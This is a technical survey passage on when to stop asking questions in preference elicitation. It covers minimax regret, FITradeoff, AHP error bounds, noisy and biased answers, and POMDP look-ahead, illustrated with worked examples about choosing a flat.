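Boutilier and colleagues tested their strategies on 45 simulated users per problem. In the car rental problem, the best strategy reduced average minimax regret from 18 percent of the best option's utility to under 2 percent in 80 questions, and almost to zero in 160. In a house-buying problem with 48 million possible houses and 160 unknown numbers, regret fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions. The strategy of halving the widest gap did much worse in the car problem, because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had.

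Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions may be a lot for a typical consumer choice, but say they deliberately chose large problems to test the computation. They consider such numbers reasonable when the stakes are high.

People struggle to compare options that differ on more than five or six attributes, so *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* separates local questions, which concern a few related attributes while neighbouring attributes stay fixed, from global questions about complete options. On a version of the car rental problem with 378 unknown numbers, most strategies reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even if they asked only local ones. On the same cars and on a database of 186 apartments, only strategies that included global questions reduced it to zero.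 Local questions show how someone ranks the possibilities within one group of attributes, but not how much that group matters compared with the others. A program can therefore start with local questions, which are easier to answer, and ask global ones only of people who want a very strict guarantee.

The number of questions needed depends less on the number of options than on the number of unknowns in the utility function. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, applied a regret limit to decision trees, in which choices alternate with chance events. Their largest trees allowed 2⁵¹¹ plans, but every outcome was an amount of one thing, such as profit, so a few numbers described the utility function. On average, it took 23 questions to limit the loss to 0.1 and 27 to limit it to 0.05.

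Benabbou and Perny's program starts with the last decisions in the tree and works backwards. At each one, it asks questions until the regret is below a fixed share of the total allowance, and then keeps a single plan. This takes less computing time but more questions than first listing every plan that could be best. On medium-sized trees, it took about a second and 20 questions, while a program that listed the plans first took 12 minutes and nine questions.

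### Stopping when one candidate is left

Some practising analysts keep asking questions until only one option could still be the best. *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* (de Almeida, Almeida and colleagues, 2016) builds this rule into FITradeoff (flexible and interactive tradeoff), a method for choices in which utility is a weighted sum of attribute scores. *A Multicriteria Decision Model for Supplier Selection in a Food Industry* (Frej, Roselli and colleagues, 2017) applies FITradeoff to choosing a supplier for a food company.

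The person first ranks the weights of the attributes. FITradeoff then presents two imaginary options that each have the worst level of every attribute except one. The first has a middling level of some attribute, and the second has the best level of the next attribute in the ranking. The person says which is better and never has to name a point of indifference. After each answer, FITradeoff uses a linear program to find and drop any real option that would not be the best under any weights consistent with the answers so far.

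For the flats, ranking the two weights shows whether w is above 0.5. If the tenant ranks quiet first, flats A and B remain. With FITradeoff, the tenant might then choose between a flat that scores 0.75 on quiet at the worst price and the cheapest possible flat in the noisiest street. The first is worth 0.75w and the second 1 − w, so the tenant prefers the first if w is above 0.571. Either choice leaves only one of flats A and B.

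When only one candidate remains, its maximum regret is zero, so FITradeoff's rule is the regret rule with a threshold of zero. The rule ignores how much the last candidates differ in value, so the questions can continue even if the difference between two suppliers is trivial. The person can still stop earlier and choose from the remaining options.

*Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments* reports simulations of 14.4 million random problems that show how many questions this takes. Ranking the weights left a single candidate in only 5 percent of the problems, but no more than five in 81 percent. The table shows how often one candidate remained after a given number of questions, for problems with 20 options and a largest weight four times the smallest.

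| Attributes | After 6 questions | After 18 questions | After 27 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 90% | 98% |
| 7 | 20% | 68% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 59% |
| 15 | 5% | 12% | 21% |

Adding attributes sharply increased the number of questions, but increasing the number of options from 20 to 70 made little difference, because most of the extra options were worse than some other option on every attribute. The traditional procedure, which finds an exact point of indifference for each pair of neighbouring attributes, takes about 12 questions for five attributes. FITradeoff finished within 12 questions in about three-quarters of five-attribute problems when the weights were unequal, and in 88 percent when they were nearly equal.

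### Choosing between the two rules

Boutilier and colleagues argue for limiting maximum regret when nobody has a reasonable starting belief about the users, because limits on utilities are much easier to obtain than probabilities. But these limits can also be wrong. Suppose the adviser treats the earlier tenants' range of weights, 0.4 to 0.6, as firm limits. Flat B then has a maximum regret of 0.02, but a tenant with a weight of 0.95 would lose 0.265. The guarantee holds only if the initial limits include everyone and every answer is correct.

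A rule that stops when the expected loss is low can still leave one person with a large loss, like the woman in the prenatal testing study whose loss would have been 0.28. A limit on maximum regret would have ruled out a loss that large, though probably after many more questions. Boutilier and colleagues report that companies using preference elicitation for procurement also want guarantees, and that they object to missing possible savings even when the odds of doing so are low.

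For a recommender that suggests films to millions of people, the expected loss is usually a better measure than the largest possible loss. Data from past users provide a starting belief about a new user's tastes, a bad suggestion does little harm, and each extra question annoys some users.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of minimax regret, which is that adding an option can switch the recommendation from one existing option to another. Suppose one flat scores 0.4 on quiet and 0.8 on price, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. If the adviser knows nothing about w, their maximum regrets are 0.2 and 0.3, so the adviser recommends the first. Then a third flat becomes available, scoring 0.9 on quiet and 0.1 on price. Its maximum regret is 0.7, the highest of the three, but it raises the first flat's to 0.5 and leaves the second's at 0.3, so the adviser switches to the second.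 An adviser who averages over a uniform belief recommends the first flat in both cases. The problem affects only an adviser who stops before minimax regret reaches zero.

Sometimes even the best questions hardly reduce the largest possible loss. If the person with the three films says that the first is worth less than 0.5, minimax regret stays at 1, although under a uniform belief the expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.18. If the person then says the same about the second film, the adviser can recommend the third with a maximum regret of 0.5. The first answer helped make this possible, but minimax regret fell only after the second. An adviser who limits maximum regret should therefore not stop just because the next answer might fail to reduce it.

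If the person runs out of patience first, the adviser can still recommend the option with the smallest maximum regret and say how large the loss could be. An adviser with a rough belief about the person's utilities can also calculate the expected loss. If it is tiny, the remaining questions would mostly serve to prove that the advice is good, and the person can decide whether that proof is worth the effort.

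## Stopping when the answers may be wrong

Both stopping rules described so far assume that every answer is true. But people misread questions, lose concentration and change their minds. An adviser who ignores this will overestimate how much each question will help, and may stop asking with a guarantee that is false.

Suppose the tenant answers the question "is w above 0.5?" correctly only 80 percent of the time. After a yes, the average weight is 0.65 instead of 0.75, and flat A scores 0.655. After a no, the average weight is 0.35, and flat C scores 0.62. The adviser can expect an average score of 0.6375, so the question is worth 0.0375, a third of its value when answers are always correct.

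| Share of answers that are correct | Value of the question |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1125 |
| 90% | 0.0750 |
| 80% | 0.0375 |
| 70% | 0.0100 |
| 60% | 0 |

If fewer than about 64 percent of answers are correct, the adviser would recommend flat B whether the answer is yes or no. A single answer therefore has no value, although several together may have some.

Suppose a tenant with a weight of 0.2, whose best flat is C, wrongly says yes. An adviser who uses minimax regret then rules out every weight below 0.5, recommends flat A and promises a loss of at most 0.05, but the true loss is 0.40.

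A standard regret rule, like the one in *RIGA* (2023), will not reveal the mistake. Once the adviser has ruled out all weights below 0.5, asking about them has no value, so the adviser never does. If the adviser did ask, and the tenant said that w was below 0.375, no weight would fit both answers, and the adviser would have none left to calculate with.

### Allowing for mistakes

The remedy is a response model that gives wrong answers some probability. With an error rate of 20 percent, a yes quadruples the odds that w is above 0.5 but leaves a 20 percent chance that it is below. The expected loss from recommending flat A is then 0.070, about 20 times the 0.0036 that an adviser would calculate by taking the answer as fact. If the threshold is 0.01, the adviser has to keep asking. A second yes to the same question reduces the expected loss to 0.023 and a third to 0.009, so the adviser can then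 stop, provided the tenant's mistakes are independent. No weight gets a probability of zero, so later answers can always correct an early mistake.

Assuming a fixed error rate is crude, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in utility. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a psychological model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until the person has enough to choose. In this model, people choose faster and more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. The model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number that is higher for more cautious people.

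If that number is 10, a tenant with a weight of 0.6 answers the question about 0.5 correctly 73 percent of the time, and a tenant with a weight of 0.9 does so 98 percent of the time. Over all weights, 14 percent of answers are wrong, and the question is worth 0.089. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over all tenants, it would be worth only 0.061. The mistakes do less harm in the first case because most come from tenants with weights close to 0.5, so a wrong answer misstates their weights only slightly.

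When answers may be wrong, no number of them can make a recommendation certain, so a guarantee must include both a limit on the loss and the chance of exceeding it. In *Actively Learning Hemimetrics with Applications to Eliciting User Preferences*, Singla, Tschiatschek and Krause (2016) use such a guarantee in estimating how large a discount would persuade someone to switch from one restaurant to another. They require every estimate to be within ε of the true figure with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume only that people are more likely to accept higher offers, and at least as likely to accept as to refuse an offer that covers their true cost of switching.

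### A bound on the chance of a wrong choice

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) turns this idea into a stopping rule for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a widely used method in which people state how many times better one option is than another. The method gives each option a positive score called a priority, and the ratio of two options' priorities should match the ratio the person stated. Comparing every pair among 15 options takes 105 answers, which is wasteful if the person only wants to find the best one.

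They assume that the logarithm of each stated ratio equals the true difference in log-priority plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.3, a typical answer is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.35, so someone whose true ratio is 2 might easily say 1.5 or 2.7. The program fits the priorities to the answers by least squares. It then calculates, for each rival, the probability that the rival is really better than the current leader, and adds these probabilities up:

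β = Σ F( −(x̂_leader − x̂_rival) / (s · √R) )

Here x̂ is an option's estimated log-priority, s is the estimated noise, and F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t, a bell curve with thicker tails that allow for uncertainty about the noise. The leader is the wrong choice only if at least one rival is better, and the probability of that is at most the sum. The sum can be well above the true probability, and even above 1, when several rivals are close.

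R measures how indirectly the answers connect the leader and the rival. If each comparison were a wire with a resistance of one ohm, R would be the resistance between them. A direct comparison gives R = 1, and a chain of four comparisons gives R = 4, because the errors of all four answers add up. Extra routes between the two options reduce R, as parallel wires reduce resistance.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the rule with seven drinks, using comparisons published by Thomas Saaty, who invented the Analytic Hierarchy Process. The person starts with six comparisons, the fewest that can connect all the drinks, and water ranks first. The table shows how each rival contributes to the bound at that point.

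| Rival | Water's priority as a multiple of the rival's | Comparisons between them (R) | Chance that the rival is really ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Soda | 2 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Tea | 4 | 2 | 4.1% |
| Beer | 4 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Milk | 4 | 4 | 7.4% |
| Wine | 12 | 5 | 3.3% |

Before rounding, these chances add up to 0.353. Milk's estimated priority is only half of coffee's, but milk contributes as much to the sum because four uncertain answers separate it from water.

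The program always asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option they have not yet compared with it directly. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that a direct comparison improves the estimate of the gap between two options more than any other single question. The person first prefers water to tea by 3 to 1. The earlier answers implied 4 to 1, so the direct and indirect estimates roughly agree, and the bound falls to 0.143. The new answer also gives a shorter route to every option that was connected through tea, so milk's share falls to 3.4 percent without a question about milk. Next, the person prefers water to beer by 3 to 1, and the bound falls to 0.049, below the chosen limit of 0.10. The program stops and recommends water after eight of the 21 possible comparisons.

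The result depends on how noisy the program assumes the answers to be. Six answers that only just connect seven options cannot contradict each other, so they give no information about the noise. The program therefore has to start with an assumed noise level, which is 0.3 in this example. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend 0.6 in practice. At that level, the same eight answers would leave the bound at about 0.27, and the program would keep asking questions.

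They also recommend changing the target to avoid asking too many questions when two options are nearly tied. The new rule limits the probability that the leader's priority is more than 5 percent below the best option's. The formula stays the same except that the program adds 0.051, which is −ln(0.95), to the leader's advantage over each rival.

### How well the bound holds

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested this rule on simulated people with known priorities, using 1,000 runs for each combination of problem size and noise. With n options, each run started with n comparisons. The program could then ask up to 2n more, but would stop early if the probability of losing more than 5 percent fell to 10 percent or less.

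| Options | True noise (σ) | Average extra questions | Questions saved | Runs stopped by the bound | Share of those losing more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 of 22 | 36% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 of 22 | 25% | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 of 22 | 17% | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 of 30 | 33% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 of 30 | 21% | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 of 30 | 11% | 28% | 9.5% |

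The rule saved between 11 and 36 percent of the extra questions. At most 9.5 percent of the runs it stopped lost too much, against a nominal limit of 10 percent, although the margin of error for the noisiest case extends to 13.5 percent. When the program assumed a noise level of 0.3 but the true level was 0.5, it stopped earlier, and between 17.1 and 17.7 percent of the stopped runs lost too much. Underestimating the noise therefore makes the rule exceed its limit, much as a starting belief that is too narrow does when answers are correct.

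In the noisiest problems with 15 options, 72 percent of runs reached the question limit without satisfying the bound. The recommendation alone would not show this, so Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's program also reports the final bound and the reason for stopping.

The rule hardly improved the choices themselves. Compared with asking a fixed number of questions, at least as many as the rule asked on average, it found the best option significantly more often in only one of the six cases. It is mainly useful because, unlike a fixed number of questions, it shows how far to trust the recommendation.

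Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also asked when an option that wins all its direct comparisons is certain, not just likely, to stay ahead once the person has compared every pair. With 11 options, even an option that wins every comparison by 9 to 1 has this guarantee only if all the answers together are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires. In the simulations, between 83 and 96 percent of such winners did stay ahead, depending on the case. But with 11 or more options, the guarantee covered at most 0.2 percent of them, so a rule that waited for it would almost never stop early.

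### Checking the bound after every answer

It may seem improper for an adviser to recalculate the chance of error after every answer and stop as soon as it is low enough, because this practice produces too many false findings in many statistical tests.

Suppose the tenant's answers are correct 80 percent of the time, and the adviser repeats the question about 0.5 until yes or no is ahead by two answers. If the adviser had instead decided in advance to ask exactly twice, a tenant whose weight is below 0.5 would have a 4 percent chance of wrongly saying yes both times. But the adviser keeps asking after one yes and one no, so wrong answers can still get two ahead later. This raises the chance of a false lead for yes to 5.9 percent.

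A Bayesian adviser calculates the probability that w is below 0.5 given the tenant's answers. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of a higher weight by four, and each no divides them by four. A lead of two for yes therefore gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 5.9 percent chance of error, whether the interview took two questions or 20. The decision to ask again depended only on earlier answers, which the calculation already includes, so it provides no further evidence about w.

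The same applies to the choice of questions. The usual formula for the accuracy of least-squares estimates requires that the comparisons be chosen independently of the answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's program violates this condition because it keeps asking about whichever option is ahead. Their bound remains valid because it concerns probability given the answers, and each new question depends on the person's priorities only through the answers already given.

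By this argument, the bound holds however the program chooses questions and decides to stop, but it may fail if the response model is wrong. Suppose the tenant has no view about quiet and price and answers at random. One answer will eventually lead by two, after four questions on average, and the adviser will report 94 percent confidence in a preference the tenant does not have.

### Regret rules with room for error

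An adviser without a starting belief can allow for mistakes by ruling out fewer utility functions. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. When a person says that they prefer x to y, the adviser rules out only the utility functions for which u(x) − u(y) is below −ε, where ε is an allowance for error in that answer. The allowances for all the answers may add up to at most Γ. The adviser then chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, or the highest guaranteed utility, over the utility functions that remain.

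For the flats, a budget of 0.1 means that a yes to the question about 0.5 rules out only weights below 0.4. Flat A is still the recommendation, but its maximum regret rises from 0.05 to 0.12. This budget covers a tenant with a weight of 0.45 who says yes by mistake, but not the tenant with a weight of 0.2, whose answer would need a budget of 0.3.

*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) covers limits on the total size of the errors and on the number of wrong answers. A limit on the number would protect even the tenant with a weight of 0.2. If at most one answer can be wrong, a single yes rules out nothing, but two yeses to the same question prove that w is above 0.5. Vayanos and colleagues prefer to limit the total size because they consider it more realistic that people make mistakes only between nearly equal options, and because limiting the number leads to overly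 cautious recommendations. Their method suits people who hesitate when options are close, while limiting the number is better for people who sometimes misread the question.

Vayanos and colleagues developed their method to help officials choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. They generated 25 possible policies from historical data and described each by 17 attributes, such as how many people would still be housed after a year and how the results differed by race, age and gender. In simulations with 50 sets of preferences, seven questions were enough to find the best policy consistently when the answers contained no errors. With errors, the recommended policy always ranked sixth or better. When the method assumed the wrong level of error, the true rank of its recommendation in the worst case changed by only about half a place on average.

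Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the method by asking 193 online workers to compare policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the program and ten chosen at random, then compared the two policies the program recommended, one from each set of answers. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the recommendation based on the program's questions and 61 chose the other.

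Nobody knows a real person's true utilities, so Johnston and colleagues could not check whether they had assumed the right amount of noise. They set it high because underestimating it could lead to wrong conclusions, while overestimating it only makes the recommendation more cautious. Every participant answered the same number of questions, so the experiment tested how the program chooses questions, not when it should stop. The final verdict was a comparison of the same kind as the other 20, so if the way the policies were presented misled people throughout, it could have misled them there too.

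### Errors that repetition cannot remove

All these methods assume that mistakes are at least partly independent. Vayanos and colleagues, for example, let the error budget grow only with the square root of the number of questions, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the errors all point in the same direction, their total grows in proportion to the number of questions and soon exceeds the budget.

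Suppose n answers all measure the same quantity, such as the tenant's weight. Each answer contains a shared error b, which is the same every time, and a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The average of the answers then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves the second half of this formula for comparisons. If a share p of a population prefers the first of two options, the share among m people drawn independently from that population equals p on average, with variance p(1 − p)/m. The proof defines the truth as the population's average answer, so b is zero. If the question misleads the whole population in the same way, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

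In the table, b is 0.1 and s is 0.5. The last column gives the typical error that a stopping rule would calculate if it treated b as zero.

| Answers | True typical error | Error calculated if b is assumed to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.112 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

The rule somewhat underestimates the error after 25 answers, and after 10,000 the true error is 20 times the calculated one. A rule that stops once the calculated error is below 0.01 will therefore stop while the true error is still 0.1.

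Suppose a tenant's true weight is 0.4, so the tenant should take flat B. The adviser's description of "the noisiest street" sounds so alarming that the tenant answers as if the weight were 0.6. The adviser then recommends flat A, which is worse for this tenant by 0.12, and each repetition of the question makes the adviser more certain of this recommendation.

Behavioural scientists have found many effects of this kind. People choose differently when they hear about a 90 percent survival rate than when they hear about a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two mean the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar effects in the ratings that developers use to train language models. In one dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two differently worded versions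 of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other.

That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and it shows that people are unstable, not that they all err in the same direction. If people react to the wording in different ways, their errors can still cancel out. But Ghafouri and colleagues also found that people who rated similar requests inconsistently gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than those of more consistent people. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether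 excluding such raters would improve reward models. Still, random errors alone would probably not move so many verdicts in one direction.

Length is a clearer case of a shared error. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of texts and preferred the higher-quality one 66.9 percent of the time. Leaving out any one person's judgments changed this figure by less than one percentage point, so it looked very reliable. The researchers then rewrote the lower-quality texts so that the shorter text in each pair became the longer one, and asked people to judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Leaving out one person at a time could not have revealed this, because the others shared the same tendency.

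Some errors are shared by all of one person's answers. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of eight AI systems on 290 items, which produced 6,960 ratings. The three used the scale very differently, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and they also favoured different systems. An analysis that treats the ratings as independent finds strong evidence of a difference between the systems (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but one that treats the three people as a sample from a larger population finds none (p = 0.76). More ratings from the same three people would measure their tastes more precisely but would reveal little about anyone else's. When the goal is to estimate the preferences of a larger population, the n in the formula is therefore the number of people, which is three here.

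Better response models can help with such differences, for example by estimating how strict each rater is and correcting for it. But if all the raters lean the same way, a model with no shared error fits their answers just as well, so the error can't be estimated or corrected. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating some questions in a later session, rewording others and changing the order of the options. They suggest doing this for a small sample because doing it for every question would be too expensive. These checks would still miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater's answers would be consistent.

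An adviser who has a rough estimate of b can include it in the stopping rule. In the example with b at 0.1 and s at 0.5, the random part of the squared error is already as small as the shared part after 25 answers, and after 100 answers the shared part makes up 80 percent of the total. Asking the same question again then adds almost nothing, even if it takes little effort. An adviser whose rule allows for shared error would stop repeating the question much sooner, report a larger remaining error, and put any further effort into different wordings or different people.

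## Looking more than one question ahead

A one-step rule values each question as if it were the last, so it stops when no single answer can change the recommendation, even if two answers together would change it.

This happens with the tenant who answers "is w above 0.5?" correctly only 60 percent of the time. The adviser recommends flat B after either answer, so a single answer is worth nothing.

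Suppose the tenant answers twice, with independent mistakes. The chance of two yeses is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if w is above 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if it is below. Both halves of the range are equally likely, so two yeses occur 26 percent of the time. They raise the probability that w is above 0.5 to 0.36/0.52, or 69 percent, and the average weight to 0.596. Flat A then scores 0.6173 and beats B by 0.0173. Two noes raise C to only 0.577, still below B, and one answer of each kind leaves the belief unchanged. The pair of answers is therefore worth 0.26 × 0.0173 = 0.0045.

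The table extends the calculation to more answers to the same question.

| Answers | Total value | Value per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.00225 |
| 3 | 0.0075 | 0.00250 |
| 4 | 0.0122 | 0.00305 |
| 6 | 0.0194 | 0.00323 |
| 8 | 0.0259 | 0.00324 |
| 10 | 0.0318 | 0.00318 |

With enough answers, the total would approach 0.1125, the value of one answer that is certain to be correct.

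### Why returns need not diminish

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information, unlike most goods, can become more valuable per additional unit as one acquires more of it. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem for cases with finitely many possible truths and answers. It requires that, as the amount of information rises from zero, the probability of each answer changes smoothly and the best choice changes continuously, starting from a single choice that is the same whatever the answer. The first small amount of information then has a marginal value of zero, so if more information is worth anything, its value must rise at an increasing rate somewhere.

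The reason is that a slight gain in accuracy makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so these changes cancel. As long as the adviser makes the same choice after every answer, the effects on expected utility cancel too.

When there are only a few options, the effect is even stronger. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that each option is then the best one over a region of beliefs, so an answer that moves the belief only slightly within that region is worthless. For the flats, any single answer with an accuracy below about 64 percent is worthless. However, even a slightly informative answer would help the adviser choose if the flats were tied, as they would be if flat B scored 0.55, the same as A's average.

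Returns may not diminish even when information is measured by the number of answers rather than their accuracy. Chade and Schlee give an example with normally distributed observations in which every new observation is worth more than the one before, but the example requires unlimited stakes. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved that with finitely many options and possible truths, the value of another observation eventually falls.

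Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, find that when a limited number of measurements must be divided among many options that look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some of the options. Suppose an adviser can ask for 50 ratings of 50 films. The films' utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 4. If the adviser asks about every film once, the top-rated film is on average 0.55 better than a random one. If the adviser picks ten films at random and asks about each five times, the top-rated film is on average 0.75 better.

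Whitmeyer shows that returns do diminish if one measures information by how far it is expected to move the belief, for instance in bits, and always asks the most valuable question that provides a given amount of information. A 60 percent reliable answer about w = 0.5 carries 0.03 bits and is worth nothing. An error-free answer to "is w above 0.997?" also carries 0.03 bits but is worth 0.0009, because a yes, though rare, makes flat A clearly the best. An adviser can choose the question but not the tenant's pattern of mistakes, so this result is of limited use when answers are noisy.

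The one-step rule is safer when returns do diminish. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove a limit on how far the rule can then fall short for an experimenter who tries one option at a time and observes a noisy reward. They show that returns do diminish in this setting when there are only two options. When the answers are yes or no, however, returns can fail to diminish even with two options. Without flat C, the tenant's first answer would still be worth zero and the first two together 0.0045.

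### Batches and limited look-ahead

The simplest remedy is to value several answers to the same question as a batch. If each answer costs the tenant 0.003, a batch of two is not worth asking for, because it costs 0.006 and gains 0.0045. A batch of eight costs 0.024 and gains 0.0259, a net benefit of 0.0019.

Frazier and Powell call their version of this remedy KG(*). *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to work by Powell and colleagues, says that it maximises the average value per measurement and gives good results where the one-step rule does poorly. In the table above, the average is highest for eight answers, but that figure is useful only if the tenant is willing to answer eight times.

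A batch wastes questions because the adviser commits to all of them in advance. After a first no, a second answer to the question about the flats cannot change the recommendation, so asking again is pointless if the limit is two questions. After a first yes, the second answer is worth 0.009. An adviser who looks two answers ahead therefore plans to ask again only after a yes. This plan gains the same 0.0045 as a batch of two but takes 1.5 questions on average, so at a cost of 0.003 per question it breaks even. Looking three answers ahead gives a net benefit of 0.0010.

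To plan several questions ahead, the adviser works backwards from the end. For every possible series of answers, they calculate the score of the best final recommendation, then decide whether the last question would be worth asking, then the one before it. The number of cases grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are 1,600 combinations of questions and answers two steps ahead and 2.56 million four steps ahead. Looking ahead a fixed number of steps can also fail in the same way as the one-step rule, if the recommendation would change only after one more answer than the rule considers.

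### Asking and recommending as one decision process

Boutilier removes the fixed horizon by treating the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model for choosing a series of actions when the true state of the world is hidden. It has the following parts:

- **State:** the person's true utility function, which stays the same throughout the interview.
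- **Belief:** the adviser's current belief about that function.
- **Actions:** every question the adviser could ask and every option the adviser could recommend.
- **Observations:** the person's answers, with a fixed probability of a wrong yes or a wrong no for each type of question.
- **Costs and rewards:** a question costs c(q) and changes only the belief. A recommendation ends the process and pays the option's expected utility under the person's true utility function.

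The value of a belief P is the value of the best action available:

V*(P) = max { EU(d, P), −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V*(P_r) }

The maximum is over all recommendations d and all questions q, the sum is over the possible answers r, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The one-step rule uses almost the same formula but allows only a recommendation after the answer. In the formula above, V* appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the chance to ask others later. The adviser needs no separate stopping rule and makes a recommendation once doing so is worth more than asking any question.

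In the flats example, if "is w above 0.5?" is the only question, the adviser's belief depends only on how far yes is ahead of no. At a cost of 0.003 per question and with no discounting, the best plan is to keep asking until yes leads by four, then recommend A, or until no leads by five, then recommend C. The interview takes 16 questions on average. It gains 0.0608 and costs 0.0483, for a net benefit of 0.0125, compared with 0.0019 for the best fixed batch and zero for the one-step rule.

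Larger problems have no such neat solution, because the belief can take infinitely many forms. Boutilier therefore approximates the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, and improves the approximation by repeatedly comparing the two sides of the equation for randomly chosen beliefs. In a problem with four outcomes and six options, this calculation took about three hours before the interview and left an average mismatch of about 2.5 percent between the two sides. Choosing a question during the interview then took a few hundredths of a second.

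Boutilier also built an example in which the one-step rule fails even if every answer is correct. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The person's utilities are between 0.9 and 1 for two neighbouring outcomes and at most 0.1 for the other four. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the favourite. There are six risky options, each giving a 50% chance of each of two neighbouring outcomes, and a safe option that always gives a seventh outcome, whose average utility is 0.75.

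Before any questions, each risky option is worth 0.35. If the person says that a particular outcome is a favourite, two pairs are still possible, and the best risky option is worth 0.725, slightly less than the safe one. No single answer can change the recommendation, so an adviser using the one-step rule asks nothing and recommends the safe option. But a second question would identify the pair, and the right risky option is worth 0.95. With error-free answers, the adviser can always find the pair in at most three questions, and needs 2.67 on average. Subtracting Boutilier's 0.02 per question takes about 0.05 off the 0.20 gain.

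Boutilier's program, which allowed for 3 percent of answers being wrong, did ask these questions. On some runs it also asked several questions about the same outcome even though it already had enough information to choose. Boutilier reports that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and he calls the results preliminary. He also ran it on a problem with 20 outcomes and 30 options and on an auction with 81 possible combinations of bids. For these he reports how accurate the approximation was and how long it took, but not whether users got better recommendations.

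Boutilier blames the loose approximation for these faults. Another cause may be the program's shortcut for beliefs that are mixtures of simpler ones. It values a question under the mixture by averaging the question's values under the parts. Boutilier derives this as an exact result, but it holds only if the same next action is best under every part. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the adviser asks a question that reveals nothing. The adviser will still recommend B, which scores 0.60. The shortcut averages C's score at w = 0 with A's score at w = 1 and gets 0.90, as if the adviser had learned the value of w. This makes useless questions look valuable, so a program that uses the shortcut may keep asking for too long.

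### When the best list is also the best question

Many recommender systems show several options at once and let the user pick one, so the list is both a recommendation and a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that if users always pick the option they like best, the best list of k options to recommend is also the best one-step question that asks the user to choose among k options. This result isn't obvious, because the options a user is most likely to want might not be the most informative ones to compare.

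The value of a list as a recommendation is the expected utility of the option the user picks. Its value as a question is the expected utility of the option the adviser would recommend after seeing the pick. The second value is never lower, because the adviser can always recommend what the user picked.

The proof replaces each option in any list with the one the adviser would recommend if the user picked it. As a recommendation, the new list is worth at least as much as the old list as a question, because the user chooses directly among the adviser's possible recommendations and can't do worse than the adviser would. So no question can be worth more than the best list is as a recommendation.

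| Pair of flats shown | Expected utility of the tenant's pick |
|---|---|
| A and C | 0.713 |
| A and B | 0.664 |
| B and C | 0.656 |

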